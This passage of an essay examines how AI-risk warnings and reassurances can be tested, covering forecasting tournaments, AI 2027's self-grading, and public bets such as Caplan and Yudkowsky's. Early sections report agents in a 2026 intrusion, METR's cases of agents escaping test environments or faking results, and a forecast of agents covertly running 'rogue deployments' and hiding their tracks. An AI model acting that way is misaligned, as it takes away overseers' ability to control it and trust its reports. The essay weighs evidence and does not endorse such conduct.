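Sceptics interpreted the attack in ways that fit their own views. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it "primarily a public-relations story" and argued that OpenAI advertises danger to make its products look powerful. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) says that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of rogue agents hides the company's responsibility. Poor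 security and badly behaved agents could both have contributed to the attack, and a company can be responsible for both.

Thickstun's explanation is harder to test because it would fit nearly any danger that OpenAI chose to announce. In this case, Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Astral Codex Ten also argued that a company would not pause its training for marketing. Alexander did say what would change his mind, promising to "eat crow" if OpenAI turned out to have needed the pause anyway.

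Some people who were worried about AI also claimed too much. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned them not to say the attack proved that alignment training doesn't work, since he suspected OpenAI had not given some of the models any such training. Alexander also criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for finding the limited damage reassuring, and compared this to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. Cowen's inference has some force if dangerous AI would usually do great damage at the first opportunity, but very little if it would start small. We can't tell from the attack which is true.

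### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People may also act on a warning, and then nobody can tell whether it was right. If the town strengthens the dam and it holds, the engineer may have saved it, or it may have been sound all along. Before the work starts, she can predict that the builders will find cracks below the waterline, which can be checked even if the town then repairs the dam.

At the end of August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months leading AI agents would probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running secretly inside an AI company against its wishes. If nobody has found one by March 2027, that would not refute her forecast. The agents may have lacked the ability, but they may also have lacked the motive or been stopped by better security. They may also be well hidden, since Cotra expects future groups of agents to cover their tracks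 better.

Researchers could test Cotra's forecast deliberately by building a sealed copy of a company's systems, telling agents to set up a hidden deployment in it, and seeing whether a security team can find the deployment. If the agents failed, that would count against the forecast, even if companies had meanwhile made their real systems safe.

Companies won't all take the same precautions, so someone warning about AI risk can also predict differences between them. METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If companies reported such cases in a standard way, she could predict how many more would occur per million tasks at companies that isolate their agents poorly than at companies that isolate them well.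 The AI Futures Project has a particular reason to make such predictions. In November 2026 it published a proposal for slowing AI development, so it is campaigning to prevent the condition on which its own forecasts depend.

### "Normal" technology

Reassurances can be just as hard to refute. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so AI could transform most people's jobs without proving them wrong. They do reject the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent species, but to make that claim testable they would need to say how much autonomy would refute it.

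Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit several mistakes in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which people who were only protecting a theory would be unlikely to do. They say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan also say that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Before 2026, the hypothesis could easily have failed, since the first known incident might have been a disaster. It is much harder to refute now, because any future disaster will come after the small incidents of 2026, and Kapoor and Narayanan could say that those were the warning. To keep the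 hypothesis testable, they could apply it separately to each new kind of harm and state how much damage the first attack of that kind would have to do to refute it.

They are cautiously optimistic that control of AI can keep pace with its abilities, given the right investments and policies. This forecast is also conditional. If control fails, they can say that the investments were too small, unless they named an amount beforehand. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner reports that a commentator named Bradley similarly expects developers to patch each new form of reward hacking as AI improves. Unless he sets a deadline, he can say that developers haven't yet patched any form that survives.

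## Forecasting tournaments, track records and work with opponents

Once a forecaster names a deadline, other people can mark that forecast right or wrong. To judge the forecaster, they need a long record, and she can make that record misleading even if every entry is true. A misleading record is hardest to produce when someone else chooses the questions before anyone knows the answers, every forecast counts, and a person with no stake in the result decides what happened. Under those conditions, a group can't get a good record through money or persuasive writing. It has to forecast well or get lucky, and luck usually becomes less likely to produce a good record as the number of questions grows.

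### Ways to inflate a record

The simplest trick is to add easy questions. Suppose a forecaster makes ten bold predictions and three come true. If she also makes 40 safe ones, such as that people will still use email, and 38 of those come true, her record rises from 30% to 82%. Readers can correct for this by comparing her with a crude method that answers the same questions. Statisticians do this with a skill score:

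skill = 1 − (her Brier score ÷ the crude method's Brier score)

A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.05 has shown no skill if a program that always predicts no change also scores 0.05, even though always saying 50% would have given her a much worse score of 0.25.

She can also report only her hits, and a crowd can produce a similarly misleading record without anyone intending it. If 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them gets all ten right. A journalist who interviews that person can check every forecast they made and find no misses. To see that the record was luck, the journalist would have to know about the other 1,023 people.

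Prizes for the best forecaster create a different problem, because they encourage people to overstate their confidence. Suppose 100 people each think an event has a 70% chance of happening, and whoever has the best Brier score wins $1,000, shared equally in a tie. If they all say 70%, each gets $10. If one of them says 100% instead, she has a 70% chance of winning the whole $1,000, although her expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.21 to 0.30. If the other 99 were already saying 100%, she would do better to say 0%, which would give her a 30% chance of winning the whole prize. The winner of such a contest is likely to be somebody who overstated her confidence and was lucky. Organisers can avoid this by paying people according to their scores instead of their rank.

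### Kurzweil's 86%

Forecasters who grade themselves can report a high score without any of these tricks. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009. He reviewed 147 of them himself in an essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, and told Fortune (2017) that 86% were correct and 78% were correct "exactly to the year". According to a breakdown quoted by Luu, who has reviewed several futurists' records, Kurzweil counted 115 predictions as correct. The higher figure adds another 12 that he called "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. AI for Good, a United Nations programme, misstates the claim on its website as 86% correct to the year.

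Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade the same book, which he divided into 172 predictions. His nine assessors judged 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A separately recruited group of volunteers was harsher, judging 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

Part of the gap comes from counting. Kurzweil had earlier claimed 102 correct predictions out of 108, so the same book contains 108, 147 or 172 predictions depending on who divides it up. In one passage, he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. An assessor marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives Kurzweil 50% for a sentence whose only bold claim was wrong. Wording also affects the score, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray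 Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticized his predictions as hard to score at all.

The volunteers could also be wrong. One reader suggested that some of them might have marked true predictions false because they didn't know how far certain technologies had already spread. But neither group had Kurzweil's reasons to be generous, and both scored him below 50%. Armstrong still thought this was respectable for such specific predictions made a decade ahead, and faulted Kurzweil mainly for his "very poor self-assessment". His predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that a later set of assessors rated 24% of them true or weakly true and 52% plainly false.

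Self-grading is less of a problem when the forecaster shows every miss. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can see that its success rate is 48% if the partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions in 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, some reaching to 2050. He began grading them once a year with Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*. Brooks and the State of AI Report still choose their own questions, so readers have to judge how hard those questions were.

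### AI 2027 after its first year

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own story by comparing the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
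| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best coding score was 72% when the forecasters made their prediction, and it rose by less than a fifth of the 13 points they expected. But revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Overall, they estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story.

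They could have led with a higher number, since the 15 individual predictions average 75% and have a median of 84%. They mentioned both figures but thought them a worse guide, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central to the pace of progress. Their headline figure averages by category instead. Choosing the less flattering method is a good sign, but the spread between methods also shows how much freedom graders have, since the same year of events can produce scores from 58% to 84%.

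The result for METR's time horizons depends on which curve the forecasters use. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their original simulation, but at 0.66 times the pace of the incorrect graph they had published. The first figure is the fairer test of the simulation, but the second is better for the public record because the graph is what readers saw in 2025.

One of the grades may be too harsh. After a METR study suggested that AI had been helping programmers less than they thought, the forecasters lowered their estimate of that help for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of the year was then about the same as their original estimate for the beginning, which made it look as if there had been almost no progress. The AI Futures Project told a reader that there had definitely been progress. The date of grading also matters. A few months later, one of the graders told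 the blog Second Thoughts that valuations, which had been growing at 44% of the predicted pace, were roughly back on trend. By August, the group's overall estimate was 70–90% of the predicted pace.

The story's descriptive passages are harder to grade. The forecasters judged most of them to be on pace, but admitted that one long passage, on how companies train AI systems, had been "an easy one" because it was already true when they wrote it. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a system is "aligned" the way they grade a coding score, at least until something goes badly wrong. The story's most frightening claims are about alignment, so a good grade for the revenue forecast does little to support them.

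Outsiders can also grade forecasts like these. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* leaves that prediction open, but marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead.

A survey with fixed questions avoids many of these arguments. In one run by The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasters were too high on a coding test called SWE-bench Verified (they forecast 88% and the result was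 81%) and too low on a hacking test called Cybench (62% and 82%). They were furthest off on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

Half of these people expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were about as accurate as the other half, who expected this later. Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about what they mean. One thinks a system that solves hard mathematics problems is close to replacing researchers, while the other thinks the tests are much tidier than real research. We can't tell from a year of benchmark results which is right.

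### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from a funder worried about AI, tested whether skilled forecasters and specialists would agree about the risk of human extinction if they had months to argue. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and asked them about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with time frames ranging from the near future to 2100. The participants worked in teams from June to October, first within their own group and later with members of the other.

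Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Nobody could collect a prize for predicting that, so the organisers mostly rewarded other things, such as forecasting smaller events that might come first, writing arguments that persuaded other participants, and guessing what other participants would say.

The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of an embarrassing mistake is far off. In support,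 they found that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

The format may also have been at fault. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when only a few were crucial. He noticed no substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress in AI was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and in 2022 he had little evidence to show them otherwise.

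The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure may not reflect the views of AI researchers in general, because it comes from people who agreed to spend months on questions about human extinction.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The guessing prizes used a method called reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams. Each team predicts the median answer the other team will give to a question such as how likely an engineered pandemic is within 25 years. Once both teams have answered, the organisers can score them the same week.

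The organisers hope that forecasters will do best by working out the truth. A forecaster who expects the other team to study the evidence carefully and report what it finds can best predict its answer by studying the evidence carefully too. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But there are other equilibria, such as the teams secretly agreeing on a number, or everyone guessing an obvious round figure because they expect everyone else to guess it. The organisers need rules that make these strategies impractical or unattractive.

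A published median makes lazy guessing much easier. A forecaster who enters a new round can look up 0.38%, submit it and expect a good score, because the other team can look it up too. If she has found a strong argument that the risk is 5%, she can expect a worse score for saying so unless the other team is likely to find it as well. The second round would then reproduce the first, and an outsider might mistake this for confirmation. The organisers could reduce the problem by asking new questions and keeping the answers secret until everyone has finished, but people who follow the subject already know the famous numbers.

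Reciprocal scoring rewards shared mistakes even when no medians are published. If both teams have read the same misleading book, each will correctly predict the other's error and score well. On short-range questions, people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to be accurate, which is good evidence that it measures something useful. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is unclear whether this holds for long-range questions, where the method is most needed.

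Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This counts against them under reciprocal scoring, but someone can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

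| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But anything that made AI improve faster than expected would have raised all four scores at once, so the true ratio is probably much closer to that of a single question.

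The experts lost their advantage outside AI. In climate technology, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon dioxide capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast change in their own fields, and this happened to make them more accurate about AI.

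Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

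The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

Skill and worry could still be related, because a score on 38 questions is partly luck. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as only 0.15 (0.3 multiplied by the square root of the remaining quarter). With 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. A modest link could therefore exist that no one can detect yet, but for now neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

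### Opponents looking for a shared test

After the tournament, the institute tried a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would count so that neither can explain it away afterwards. In the institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

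Even the best questions were not expected to change participants' estimates much. Suppose a worried participant would raise her estimate from 20% to 26% if the answer to a question were yes, and she gives yes a 25% chance. To be consistent, she must plan to lower her estimate to 18% if the answer is no, since 0.25 × 26% + 0.75 × 18% = 20%. Both estimates are still far above that of a sceptic who starts near 0.1%. The institute estimated that one of the top questions would close the gap by about one percentage point out of 20, and neither group moved far towards the other during the project.

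The search did find that the two groups were closer on a longer-term question about a wider range of bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics put the chance of such an outcome in the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. The sceptics therefore accepted that AI could do harm, but mainly doubted that it could do so much damage so soon. The exercise is also hard to imitate, because a participant who names a test in front of her opponents lets them hold it against her if she fails.

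The institute's expert panel, LEAP, follows a larger group over time. Its first results, in 2025, included the 23% average for a "rapid" scenario that the institute had to reword. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI would have to beat a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

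Superforecasters were slightly less sceptical than experts here, unlike in 2022, though this panel has different members. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's benchmark forecasts can be checked against outside results, but the panel itself will vote on whether AGI has arrived, and members who have spent years calling it distant may be slow to agree that it is here.

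### From accurate forecasts to extinction

A good record is a reason to trust a forecaster on questions similar to the ones she got right. The tournament's experts did better on AI benchmarks, so it makes sense to prefer their view of how quickly AI will pass the next few tests. It is much less clear that we should also prefer their estimate of 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The organisers later asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction rose only to 1%, a third of the experts' original estimate. On these figures, doubts about the speed of AI explain only part of the disagreement. The rest is about what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

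The superforecasters' wider record can't settle it in their favour either. The no-change rule also did well on those questions, partly because many of them were about unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would put the probability of extinction at zero, and its score on hydrogen prices would not prove that estimate correct.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

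The question about METR is closer to the real dispute because it is about whether AI systems could escape control, not just how clever they are. A forecaster who did well on many such questions would deserve more trust about loss of control than one who had only predicted test scores, but she would still be extrapolating from systems that people had managed to study and shut down.

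## Public bets and personal sacrifice

Two people who want to bet have to agree on the wording themselves, whereas tournament organisers write the questions for everyone who enters. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world before 2030. Few warnings or reassurances about AI are as specific as their terms, which Caplan (2017) published. Under these terms, the world has not ended if "biological humans" are still running around on its surface. The terms also cover what happens if the government retires its inflation index, and who inherits the debt.

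The odds of a bet also indicate how confident the bettor is. Someone who risks $a to win $b should accept only if she thinks her chance of winning is above a ÷ (a + b), so a person who stakes $300 against $100 is claiming to be at least 75% sure. We can infer this only if she cares about the money and gets nothing else from the bet, but people who bet on the future of humanity usually want publicity too.

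### Five metals in the 1980s

The biologist Paul Ehrlich believed that population growth would soon exhaust the planet's resources. He once said he would "take even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". The economist Julian Simon thought that shortages lead people to find new supplies and substitutes, and he challenged Ehrlich to name any raw materials he expected to become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. In 1980 the two sides priced a basket containing $200 worth of each metal. If the basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would.

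All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. The real price of the basket had fallen by 36%, according to Human Progress' *Luck or insight*. Consumer prices had risen by nearly 60% over the decade, so the original $1,000 was worth almost $1,600 in 1990 money, and Ehrlich paid roughly 36% of that.

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) ran the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, and the real bet fell in one of his 15 worst periods. The article on Human Progress, a website sympathetic to Simon, measures prices in hours of work instead of inflation-adjusted dollars, which gives Simon 54.2% of the bets. It also applies a clause that would have cancelled the original bet if the United States was at war on the settlement date. Without the war years, Simon wins 69.9%.

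Both changes favour Simon. Wages rose faster than inflation over the century, so a metal whose price only kept up with inflation took fewer hours of work to buy. Wars can raise metal prices, and the years excluded for the War on Terror probably include much of the commodity boom after 2000. But Ehrlich's 61.6% is weak evidence too, because the 99 periods overlap and cover only ten separate decades.

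Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) checks each metal separately and finds a roughly even split between Simon and Ehrlich. It also shows that real prices have changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Both men were arguing about the long run, so these figures are better evidence for Simon than his winning the bet. If his theory gave a 60% chance of cheaper metals after ten years and Ehrlich's gave 40%, the win should have raised a neutral observer's confidence in Simon's theory only from 50% to 60%.

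The bet was better evidence of Simon's confidence than of Ehrlich's. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats it as a short sale by Simon, who would profit if prices fell and lose if they rose. Ehrlich could lose no more than the value of the basket, but Simon's possible losses had no limit.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, which he refused. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak worked out who would have won in *Care to Wager Again?*. According to *Truth Serum*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, they gave Ehrlich and Schneider 11 of the bets for the first decade and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. One of the bets was that people in developing countries would have less firewood each. Simon complained that this was like betting on the condition of the track instead of the athletes' performances. People burn less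 firewood as they get richer, so he could have lost that bet because he was right about rising living standards. He would have won on most of the measures he preferred, such as life expectancy and food supply, but not on skin cancer.

Caplan argues that anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept, and that a bet has force because both sides agree beforehand on what counts. He also thinks the prospect of betting made Ehrlich more reasonable, since the 15 claims contained none of his usual hyperbole. That seems right, but a bet makes people careful only about the claims they write down, and these were far from Ehrlich's predictions of mass famine.

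### Collecting after the end of the world

A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on extinction cannot collect, so Caplan and Yudkowsky had the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

For the pessimist, this is a loan that he may never have to repay. Suppose Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% a year above inflation, so that $100 would cost him $129 after 13 years. If p is his probability that the world ends first, he breaks even when

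200 × (1 − p) = 100 × 1.02¹³ ≈ 129, which gives p ≈ 35%

Yudkowsky should accept the bet only if he puts the chance of doom above 35%. Caplan should accept if he puts it below 35% and trusts Yudkowsky to pay.

The threshold depends heavily on the interest rate. If the world survives, Yudkowsky will have paid about 5.5% a year above inflation, because 1.055¹³ is about 2. Anyone who already owed money at a higher rate, such as on a credit card, would gain from these terms even if he were certain the world would survive. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan.

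Yudkowsky also warned readers not to treat the bet as a strong statement of his views. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo, while Caplan kept winning. He said he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck to save the world. Because his stated motive was a joke and the stake was $100, we can't conclude from the bet that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%.

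Caplan's perfect betting record is hard to interpret too. One commenter thought his skill lay in finding people willing to make bad bets. If so, his record is like that of a forecaster who pads it with easy questions.

A second pessimist, Greg Colburn, later accepted Caplan's offer. Caplan says in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the same bet. The lack of takers doesn't mean people who fear AI are insincere, because someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction this century should turn these terms down.

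The same man, whose name is usually spelled Colbourn, made a larger bet in 2024, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. His opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports, and Colbourn owes twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives to the end of 2027. Doubling the money in three and a half years is equivalent to interest of about 22% a year, while Colbourn said he could otherwise borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10%. At that rate, the bet makes financial sense only if he puts the chance of extinction above about 30%. This makes it stronger evidence of his beliefs than Yudkowsky's bet is of his, though Colbourn also hoped that a large sum would attract attention.

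A commenter pointed out that if Colbourn has to set aside €20,000 to guarantee repayment, he could give €10,000 of it to PauseAI now and keep the rest. Prepayment helps a pessimist only if he can spend the money without setting aside enough to repay it, and then the optimist has to worry that the pessimist won't pay.

Another reader wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 as a bet on what happens after superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created an unaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought the chance of that outcome was below 1%. This bet addresses the main dispute more directly than one with a fixed date, because the pessimist cannot lose just because AI progress is slow.

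### Bets on milestones

People can also avoid the collection problem by betting on what AI will do before any catastrophe. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out such a bet between Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

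To accept these odds on financial grounds, Brundage would have to be at least 91% sure of winning. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. Two others are writing Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the three prize-level ones. The judges may also find it hard to agree on what deserves an Oscar.

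The bet is still open. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, but that figure doesn't reflect progress since then. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

Caplan has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, about whether AI will transform the economy by the end of 2044. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects dramatic change but doesn't know whether it will be good or bad. One way Karnofsky can win is if world output increases hugely. Caplan decides whether the conditions are plausibly met, so Karnofsky is trusting his opponent to be fair. A win for Karnofsky would show that Caplan had underestimated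 AI, but people could still disagree about whether AI was dangerous.

### A private offer to people who expected the Rapture

All these bettors chose in public, where they could gain attention or approval. In *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered a similar choice in private to followers of Harold Camping, an American radio preacher. Camping taught that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and leave everyone else to suffer until the world's destruction that October. He claimed that 21 May fell exactly 722,500 days after the crucifixion. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars spreading the message.

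If Camping was right, money would be useless to both the saved and the damned after 21 May. In the two weeks before that date, the researchers set up a table outside his Bible study in California and asked people on their way out to choose between $5 now and larger sums in four weeks. For comparison, they offered the same choice to Seventh-day Adventists, who expect Judgment Day but reject attempts to predict its date.

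Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball. Participants who had circled its amount got a cheque for that sum, dated four weeks ahead, and the others got $5 immediately. Exaggerating could not increase the amount on a ball, so participants did best by answering honestly. Someone who circled every amount from $5 up would get $79 on average if the choice counted.

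Of the 23 Camping followers in the analysis, 22 preferred $5 now to any later amount, including $500. The other would wait for no less than $200, while the median Adventist would wait for $7. If Camping's followers were as patient as the Adventists, they would also have accepted about $7 later had they been sure that life would go on. Refusing $500 then implies that they put the chance of life going on at no more than 7 ÷ 500, or 1.4%, and were at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture.

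The Adventists' answers make it unlikely that the followers misunderstood the choice or distrusted the researchers. Augenblick and colleagues also gave some participants a 50% chance that their choice would count and others a 6% chance, to see whether people would give up the belief when holding it became more expensive. They found no difference, but a group of 23 is too small to rule one out. About half of the people they approached withdrew after reading the consent form, and some objected that the experiment resembled gambling.

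A follower might also have refused the $500 without being 98.6% sure, because he believed God could see his choice even if his neighbours couldn't. If he thought only complete faith would save him, he might have taken the $5 to avoid showing doubt. Ethics rules also prevented the researchers from offering sums large enough to test that loyalty. But several participants said they were making real financial decisions on the same assumption, and journalists reported that other followers were spending their savings.

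The Rapture did not come. Within hours, members of an online forum suggested that Camping had meant midnight in Jerusalem, and then that they had forgotten daylight saving time. On 23 May he announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place. His followers had turned down better odds than almost anyone who bets on AI has, and they were wrong. Like the man who sold his house, they gave good evidence that they believed the prediction, but no evidence that the date was right.

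### Doom and interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. People who expect AI to kill them have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. If lenders normally want 2% a year above inflation, a 1% yearly chance of extinction should raise that rate to about 3%, because 1.02 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.03. A 3.3% yearly chance would raise the rate to the 5.5% in Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet.

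People who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, since they expect to need the money less later. Either expectation should push up long-term real interest rates. Those rates were low when Chow and his colleagues wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, in the next 30 years.

Critics reply that investors may be wrong. Chow and his colleagues answer that anyone who thinks so can profit by betting that interest rates will rise. But they profit only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. Traders who expect a sudden catastrophe therefore have little reason to correct the price. Another objection is that workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which would lower interest rates.

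Interest rates also respond to government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks, so a rise would be weak evidence that investors had become worried about AI. It would be even weaker evidence of danger, because hopes of sudden wealth also raise rates. The argument is most useful against the claim that investors already expect a catastrophe soon, but it doesn't show whether they ought to expect one.

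### Giving up money

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people decide whom to believe partly by watching for credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that would be a sacrifice for someone who did not hold the belief. If a man says a mushroom is safe and then eats it, his neighbours have more reason to trust him than if he had only said so. Henrich used the idea to help explain how martyrdom and celibacy spread religious beliefs.

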